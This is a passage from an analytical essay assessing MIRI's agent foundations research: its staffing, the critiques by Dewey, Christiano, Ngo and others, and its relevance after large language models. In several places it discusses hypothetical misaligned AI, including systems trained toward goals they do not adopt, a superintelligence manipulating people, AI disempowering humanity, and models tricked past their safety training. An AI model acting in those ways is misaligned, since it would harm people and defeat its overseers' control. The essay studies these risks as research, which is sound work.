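Soares thought theoretical work belonged mostly to the long pieces. In mathematics and physics, he argued, a generation often has to grow up with a flawed set of concepts before anyone understands the subject well enough to replace them. In his example, only four people can work on the long pieces at once, so a fifth theorist would add nothing. But if much of the agenda consisted of short pieces, a team of ten would be badly understaffed by the same reasoning. Soares said his real view was more complicated than the example, and he did not estimate how the work on agent foundations divided between long and short pieces.

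One reader replied that putting the slow work first assumes someone already knows how to assign researchers to problems, which researchers may learn only from work that many people can do at once. The same reader thought theory was unusually serial but that engineering could go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Someone who shared Soares's view answered that engineers could work in parallel only after theorists had established how to approach the problem.

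Soares also found that leading alignment researchers rarely sped up one another's work. Each new one tended to pursue a new direction, sometimes with one or two partners who shared their view, as Appel did with Kosoy. Soares had tried several ways to get such researchers to lead work in a common direction, but none had worked.

The agenda's early history conflicts with this. Christiano, who later led a very different approach to alignment, helped produce the sound infinite chain, FairBot and reflective oracles. Taylor supplied the continuity argument that made Garrabrant's criterion for logical induction work. Strong researchers did build on each other's work when they shared a precise problem, so the difficulty Soares described may be worst before anyone has stated the problem.

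### The case that people were scarce

One reader of MIRI's 2024 update estimated in a reply that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and thought the field had given up too early. The reader argued that major conceptual advances often look like one person "doing some weird thing over there" until that person publishes something others can follow, and gave Newton, Darwin and Einstein as examples. The reader thought that within ten years people might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, but worried that general hopelessness and the turn towards policy would discourage people from trying.

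MIRI may have made its own shortage worse. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and that Taylor was the only staff member with much practical machine learning experience.

The 2016 reviews suggest that potential collaborators existed. One reviewer listed more than a dozen researchers who had already worked on learning from delayed feedback. Another was studying a topic related to the paper on coherent probabilities. This reviewer was "quite enthusiastic about the general space" but found MIRI's particular problems unexciting. Such researchers might not have joined MIRI, but they could have corrected its proofs or pointed out existing methods sooner.

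Soares replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science. He hoped that some deep problems only looked hard because people were using the usual tools. He thought MIRI's most interesting discoveries came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". If so, the agenda had room for more people willing to explore unusual questions, including some less exceptionally talented than Yudkowsky demanded.

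In 2022 Soares thought this kind of research deserved "far more effort", although he was too pessimistic about it to want everyone to take it up. One reader asked why MIRI didn't then do more to bring people in. MIRI had plenty of money but wasn't trying to expand the team. Its leaders doubted they could finish in time, which could explain this, so the decision is weak evidence of how much additional researchers would have achieved.

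### People with different starting points

The two shortages overlap because new ideas come from people. The reader who commented on MIRI's update wanted more researchers whose basic assumptions differed from those already in the field. Twenty people who share a mistaken assumption may all get stuck at the same point, but someone who doesn't share it may get past that point.

A simple model shows how much variety could matter. Suppose that every line of research would eventually succeed, and that the time it needs is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50 years. If *n* people follow independent lines, the average wait for the quickest to succeed is

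10 + 40/(*n* + 1) years.

| Independent lines of research | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years |
| 4 | 18 years |
| 9 | 14 years |
| 19 | 12 years |

If 19 people all follow the same line of research and cannot speed one another up, the average wait is still 30 years. Soares accepted that extra lines would save time, but expected them to save only a little. In this model, the first few extra lines save the most time, and the wait never falls below 10 years, however many people join. A small group therefore has much to gain from a few recruits who think differently, even if he was right that each line needs long, uninterrupted thought.

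Progress on the shutdown problem fits this view, since most of it came from outsiders who applied old ideas that MIRI's researchers had not tried. Open Philanthropy also valued variety. It made its 2016 grant partly because MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard safety measures and so might notice problems that others missed. MIRI could add variety to the wider field even if its own researchers thought alike.

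Variety also has drawbacks, because researchers with different assumptions find it harder to check one another's work, and somebody has to notice when their results fit together. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that progress, including progress from AI labour, depends on whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the means of dividing up the work and combining the results.

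### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the staffing record fits either explanation. Output rose up to 2016, which could reflect more hours of work or the arrival of a few people with unusual ideas. A handful of people wrote most of the research, which could reflect rare talent or just a small staff.

A few observations help distinguish between the explanations. A shortage of hours does not explain why the core of logical induction came together in a day after months of failed attempts. Missing ideas are a poor explanation for why Demski and colleagues' simplest tiling theorem took so long to appear, since its proof is only a few lines. The estimate of 20 qualified people for Fallenstein and Kumar's project points to a shortage of training, which money could have relieved only after several years.

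These are single cases, and the agenda produced perhaps a dozen major results by overlapping groups of authors. With numbers this small, one person's arrival or departure can look like a trend. There is also no comparison group, since nobody gave the same problems to a large group of mathematicians, or to a group who had never read Yudkowsky. MIRI selected the people it hired, so their record is weak evidence of what people it rejected or never met would have done.

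MIRI has published few of its failed attempts, though they would be more informative than its successes. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, in some areas nobody outside MIRI knows what its researchers tried or why it did not work. Many attempts failing at the same point would suggest a missing idea, while promising attempts dropped for lack of time would suggest that MIRI needed more people.

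## Were these the right problems?

A bigger team or a better idea would have done little for AI safety if MIRI was working on the wrong problems. Critics have said for years that it was, for different reasons. Some doubt that problems such as logical uncertainty matter for alignment at all. Others accept that they matter but think the mathematics of idealised agents is a poor way to approach them. A narrower complaint is that the answers would help only with a kind of AI that nobody has built, and not with neural networks that learn by gradient descent.

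### Dewey's 10%

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a detailed criticism in 2017. He limited it to four topics on the 2014 list: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. After many attempts to write down why MIRI thought these so important, he settled on a simple version of the argument:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and past some point people may be unable to intervene.
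2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers should therefore start by working out such an account.

Nate Soares called this a decent summary but softened the third step. He thought mistakes that look small early on can make a system extremely hard to align later. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and that choice was still causing security holes decades later. Soares thought that with most serious flaws, the system would probably fail to work, or its developers would see that it was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. He did not expect most such flaws to end in catastrophe.

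Dewey agreed that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and for most of the reasons MIRI gave. His doubts were about whether better ones would be any use, and he put rough numbers on them:

- He gave a 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems.
- Few AI researchers supported the work, which lowered his confidence further. He gave about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned systems, assuming they had done little other alignment research.
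- He was 75% confident that other research was more promising. Taking that research into account halved his estimate to about 10%.

He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest he had to an example was that two accomplished machine learning researchers found AIXI a useful source of inspiration. A practical system would have to approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Someone might correctly describe a neural network as a rough version of Solomonoff's ideal predictor without learning anything about how the network fails.

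Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, and hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help engineers as Bayesian reasoning helps them understand why a learning method works. In comments that Open Philanthropy published the year before, he had written that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic as a tool because any general system has to cope with questions it lacks the time to settle by deduction. That is a good reason to think the problem is real, but a weaker reason to expect MIRI's solution to carry over to a very different kind of system.

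Dewey took seriously the possibility that the lack of support among AI researchers had social causes. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance that philosophers had neglected for social reasons. But academics had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, including corrigibility and value specification, while leaving the four more abstract topics alone. They were evidently willing to borrow from an unusual institute outside the universities.

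Dewey still wanted the work to continue, because almost nobody else would do it and because he respected MIRI's researchers enough to think there was more than a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

### Christiano's alternative

The research that Dewey preferred came largely from Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on several of its early results. Christiano wanted to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought this training did not have to be exact. Even a system with only the vaguest idea of what its user wants would know that the user does not want to be killed, and it would ask when unsure, so its mistakes would tend to correct themselves.

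*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* calls the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets". It counts Christiano and most safety researchers in industry among the Prosers, who want to align ordinary AI, and most people at MIRI among the Poets. Both camps think AI is dangerous. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

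Christiano also accepted most of MIRI's argument for studying how agents reason. According to that argument, a system can solve hard problems only by choosing its thoughts and actions for their consequences. If engineers find such a system by searching blindly through possible programs, it will contain that kind of reasoning, but nobody will understand how the reasoning works. Christiano disagreed about what researchers should do next, and he considered three reasons they might need a better theory of decisions.

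One reason to study decision theory is that many decision theories approve of themselves. An agent that starts with a bad one may never see a reason to change it, so its designers have to choose correctly the first time. Christiano answered that an agent that defers to people can start with a mistaken theory and let them correct it. Another reason is that an agent that reasons badly may fail in strange ways, such as giving in to blackmail by a distant superintelligence. Christiano thought people were about as likely to make such mistakes as an AI system that deferred to them, so he considered the problem separate from alignment and less urgent. The third reason, which he did not rebut, is that without a theory, the methods people understand may lose out to more effective ones that they don't.

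His answer about deference makes decision theory less urgent, but it depends heavily on corrigibility, which was also on the 2014 list. If nobody can make a capable agent defer reliably, the decision theory the agent starts with matters again.

Christiano wanted to align existing methods first and worry about new ones as they appeared. In an exchange on Arbital, he suggested that nearly all of MIRI's problems could be turned into ordinary learning problems, and that researchers should check this before solving them by hand. Yudkowsky mainly worried that researchers might not be able to test the idea before mistakes became critical. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano cared more about aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for a system with very narrow abilities.

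Much of the dispute was about gradient descent. Yudkowsky compared it to natural selection, which favoured humans only for spreading their genes but produced a general intelligence with hundreds of goals, none of which is to spread its genes as widely as possible. He expected gradient descent to go wrong in the same way, so that a system trained hard enough to do something would become intelligent without having that thing as its goal.

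Christiano replied that no one was guiding evolution to avoid this outcome. Trainers can test a system in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different behavior, and they can use a slightly less capable AI to help supervise it. He also thought trainers needed only something like docility. Breeding an animal to be docile is much easier than breeding it to care about one exact goal, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with existing methods. One reader looked for an answer to this argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book and couldn't find one.

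### Whether reasoning has an exact theory

In 2018 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, criticised an assumption he called "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which has an exact equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can calculate it from a few basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought agent foundations appealed to people who expected intelligence to resemble momentum. He expected it to be more like fitness, because the intelligence we can observe, in animals, people and neural networks, is messy.

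Abram Demski objected that his work did not depend on the assumption, and he did not believe there was a true decision theory to be found. He worked on the subject because he was confused about it, and making AI safe seemed fairly hopeless while people remained so confused. Biologists study fitness even though it has no neat formula, and the theory of evolution uses it to explain a great deal. If there is something like a theory of evolution for reasoning, alignment researchers should want it.

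Ngo then restated his objection by comparing rationality to fitness. One animal can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" means nothing. He thought perfect rationality might be equally meaningless, and that MIRI was mainly studying it. Demski had some sympathy with this, since he had been moving away from ideal agents himself. But he pointed out that logical induction is about how a reasoner with limited computing power improves, and said the whole agenda was an attempt to make an inherited ideal more realistic.

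Rohin Shah expected any theory of rationality to be too imprecise to support many layers of further work. A programmer can write a search engine without thinking about logic gates because each layer of a computer is so reliable that the layer above can ignore its details. A less precise theory supports only conclusions close to it. Doctors can use the theory of evolution to predict that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, for instance, but nobody can build ten further layers of theory on that prediction. This limit would be a problem for MIRI's research, which was many layers away from the systems that engineers were training.

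Demski answered that a case for safety needs only a few assumptions, each very likely, rather than a theory that predicts everything, just as computer security experts can defend a system without an exact model of the attacker. Shah replied that those assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build. His objection is harder to answer than Ngo's original point because it applies even if a useful theory of reasoning exists. Someone would still have to show how the theory's conclusions apply to a particular machine.

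Ngo now holds a view very close to the one he had criticised. In 2026 he wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that agency follows "scale-free" principles, the same for small agents and large ones. Technical alignment researchers can therefore learn from what social scientists know about economies, societies and governments, and social scientists can learn from alignment research. This supports the idea of a general theory of agents, though not obviously MIRI's way of looking for one, which made little use of evidence about societies.

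### Four purposes and the record

The table sets each of the four justifications that Rice and Manheim distinguished against the results so far.

| Justification | What it requires | Record by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some help with some part of safety | Met, mainly by the work on corrigibility |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agents, which then helps people align AI | Clearer thinking about logical uncertainty, but no known benefit to a real system |
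| Precise specification | A theory good enough to build one advanced system that people understand | Not met |
| Prediction | A theory that covers any advanced system, however people built it | Not met, though natural latents are a step towards it |

AI developers now ask their models to accept correction, so the agenda has been of some use. But this topic, corrigibility, is not among the four that Dewey criticised, and those have produced much less. Wei Dai thought decision theory could at least help people recognise failures that come from flawed decision procedures. He also feared that such research might speed up AI more than it made AI safe, and gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on it. There is little sign of that harm so far, because companies made their advances without the theory.

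Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended decision theory as deconfusion, arguing that puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination are worth studying simply because they expose holes in our best account of good reasoning. Yudkowsky compared aligning AI without such understanding to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. Ngo objected that work on machine learning can clear up confusion too. One person who has mentored newcomers to the field thinks that early MIRI's biggest contribution was its informal philosophical writing, and that its emphasis on advanced mathematics led capable people to believe they had nothing to offer. If so, the deconfusion was worthwhile, but much of it could have been done without the theorems.

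Demski wrote in 2020 that he expected people to eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. A precise specification of that kind would have been enough if the builders of advanced AI had waited for the theory and then used it. Instead, companies used machine learning to train very capable systems whose inner workings nobody designed, and a theory now has to cover those systems to be of much help. That is the most demanding of the four standards. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had promised to meet it, but John Wentworth does aim to. He wants something like statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas will behave when they could never work it out particle by particle from quantum mechanics.

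### After large language models

Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that anyone who succeeded in building general AI would need to understand rationality well enough to make a working reasoner "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Companies have since built large language models without a theory of counterfactuals, logical uncertainty or self-trust, which is strong evidence that capable AI does not need one.

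Safe AI might still need a theory of how AI systems reason. In 2020 Demski thought people could quite possibly reach powerful AI "blindly", with enough computing power and tricks, but that they would need much better understanding to align it with high confidence. Language models are consistent with that view. Evidence against it would be a very capable system that people had good reason to trust even though nobody had a theory of how it reasons. A theorist writing from a recent workshop in Sydney on the mathematics of AI safety pointed out that engineering methods have not proved robust even for current models, which users can still trick into ignoring their safety training. The theorist conceded that if nobody could do that, it would be harder to argue that the field needs new ideas.

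The same theorist thought that, of MIRI's problems, trust in successors had lost the most relevance. MIRI had imagined a program in readable code that becomes powerful by understanding and rewriting itself. Such a program runs into the Löbian obstacle. An AI software engineer made of trillions of opaque numbers would probably train a new model instead of editing itself, and so face the same alignment problem as human engineers.

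On this account, not knowing what a neural network will do is much like ordinary scientific ignorance. A neuroscientist with a complete live recording of someone's brain, but too little time to analyse it all, is in much the same position as a colleague with cruder sensors. Both can learn more by running tests, and neither needs a new theory of probability to do so.

The theorist also argued that if people can align the first AI that is better than they are at this work, that AI should be able to align the next one by similar means. If people can't align it, they would rather it did not know how to pass on its goals. The theorist concluded that research on the Löbian obstacle is not urgent in either case. This seems right for the original version of the problem, in which an agent trusts only proofs, but people still have to align the first such AI, which is the hardest step. The argument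 also applies less to Demski's broader work on trust, which the theorist found plausible.

Other problems remained after the technology changed. MIRI's side had always expected a superintelligent system to understand what people value, if only to manipulate them better. The difficulty was getting it to care, so language models' apparent understanding of human values doesn't settle the old worry about machines with inhuman goals, though some people conclude that the worry was mistaken. The Sydney theorist considers getting a system to pursue any particular goal the main unsolved problem.

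Wentworth describes a related difficulty in *The Plan* (2023). ROME is a method for editing a neural network by locating a simple component of its internal numbers that seems to represent a particular concept, and changing it. Wentworth thinks ROME and its variants do not work very reliably, because each component carries several meanings. People choose the concepts in advance, and the network may divide up the world differently. This is ontology identification, the diamond problem of 2014, in a system that learned by gradient descent. The complaint that MIRI's problems have nothing to do with such systems is therefore too broad, though the 2014 agenda did not explain how to solve the problems in them.

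Today's funders of theory also ask about the training process, which the 2014 list did not cover. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants researchers to predict how sensitive a model's internal settings are to its training data, and to identify which training methods make helpful behaviour more likely.

### How the field would know it was succeeding

Jessica Taylor, who had worked on the agenda at MIRI, wrote in 2024 that it was now "unambiguously a failed project". She saw it as part of Yudkowsky's larger ambition, which he called executable philosophy, to produce philosophical analyses exact enough to help someone write a program, and to do so within years or decades rather than centuries. MIRI's open problems were the gaps in that philosophy, and it planned to recruit gifted mathematicians and computer scientists to fill them.

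Taylor offered two explanations for the failure. The philosophy may have been mostly right and the plan for completing it wrong, or the philosophy itself may have been a bad place to start. The writer David Chapman holds a view of the second kind. He thinks that reasoning well includes judging when and how to apply a formal system, and that no formal system captures this judgement. If he is right, even the most talented researchers could not have completed the agenda. Taylor thought that it was too early to build a replacement, but that people trying to understand deep learning might develop better ideas about agency.

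Her readers were more forgiving. One thought about ten people had done far better in ten years than anyone should have expected. Another found it odd to give up on explaining reasoning mathematically because one institute had not finished, when the project is at least as old as Turing's work on computation. Both points fairly defend the subject, but they are a weaker defence of MIRI's plan, which needed answers before other people built advanced AI.

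The agenda is hard to judge partly because the field has no standard way to check its work. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that the field differs from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. Mathematicians can succeed by proving an interesting theorem even if it describes nothing real, and scientists can test a theory against observations. Altair wants to understand how powerful agents would really behave, but none exist yet, and they would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. He does not think current AI models behave this way, and he says he has never felt that he needed an experiment next.

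Altair's model is the theory of computation. Turing worked out what computers can and cannot do in 1936, before anyone had built a modern computer. Altair doubts that experiments helped him, and thinks people likewise already have enough experience of agents and need to understand that experience better.

One reader replied that most elegant mathematics never becomes useful, and that people remember the exceptions because they make good stories. Computation, the reader argued, may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The reader added that Altair already has agents to study, namely people and today's AI models. If his theory explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first dangerous AI, which may resemble them more than it resembles an ideal agent.

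A defender replied that thought alone had produced some of the most important concepts in science, including information theory and much of Einstein's work on relativity. The defender added that most experiments are forgotten too, so a low success rate does not show that an approach is worthless. The critic accepted that thinking comes first but insisted that those theories were accepted because they held up against observation.

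The critic is more convincing about testing, but not about whether theory is worth doing. Agent foundations did have tests of a sort. For six months, the methods Garrabrant's group tried kept failing the Benford test, and everyone agrees that an agent with a sound theory of choice should take the ten-dollar bill. Such puzzles can show that a theory is wrong, but not that solving them would make any AI system safer. Dai had noticed the same weakness in philosophy generally, where people's conclusions tend to diverge when they can't check their ideas by experiment or proof.

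A theory of agents could be tested in the second way if it implied something definite about an existing system. Thornley and his colleagues tested his work on shutdown this way, using language models. Altair would probably object that those models are too weak to be the kind of agent he means, but he has not said how capable a system would have to be before its behaviour could count against his theory.
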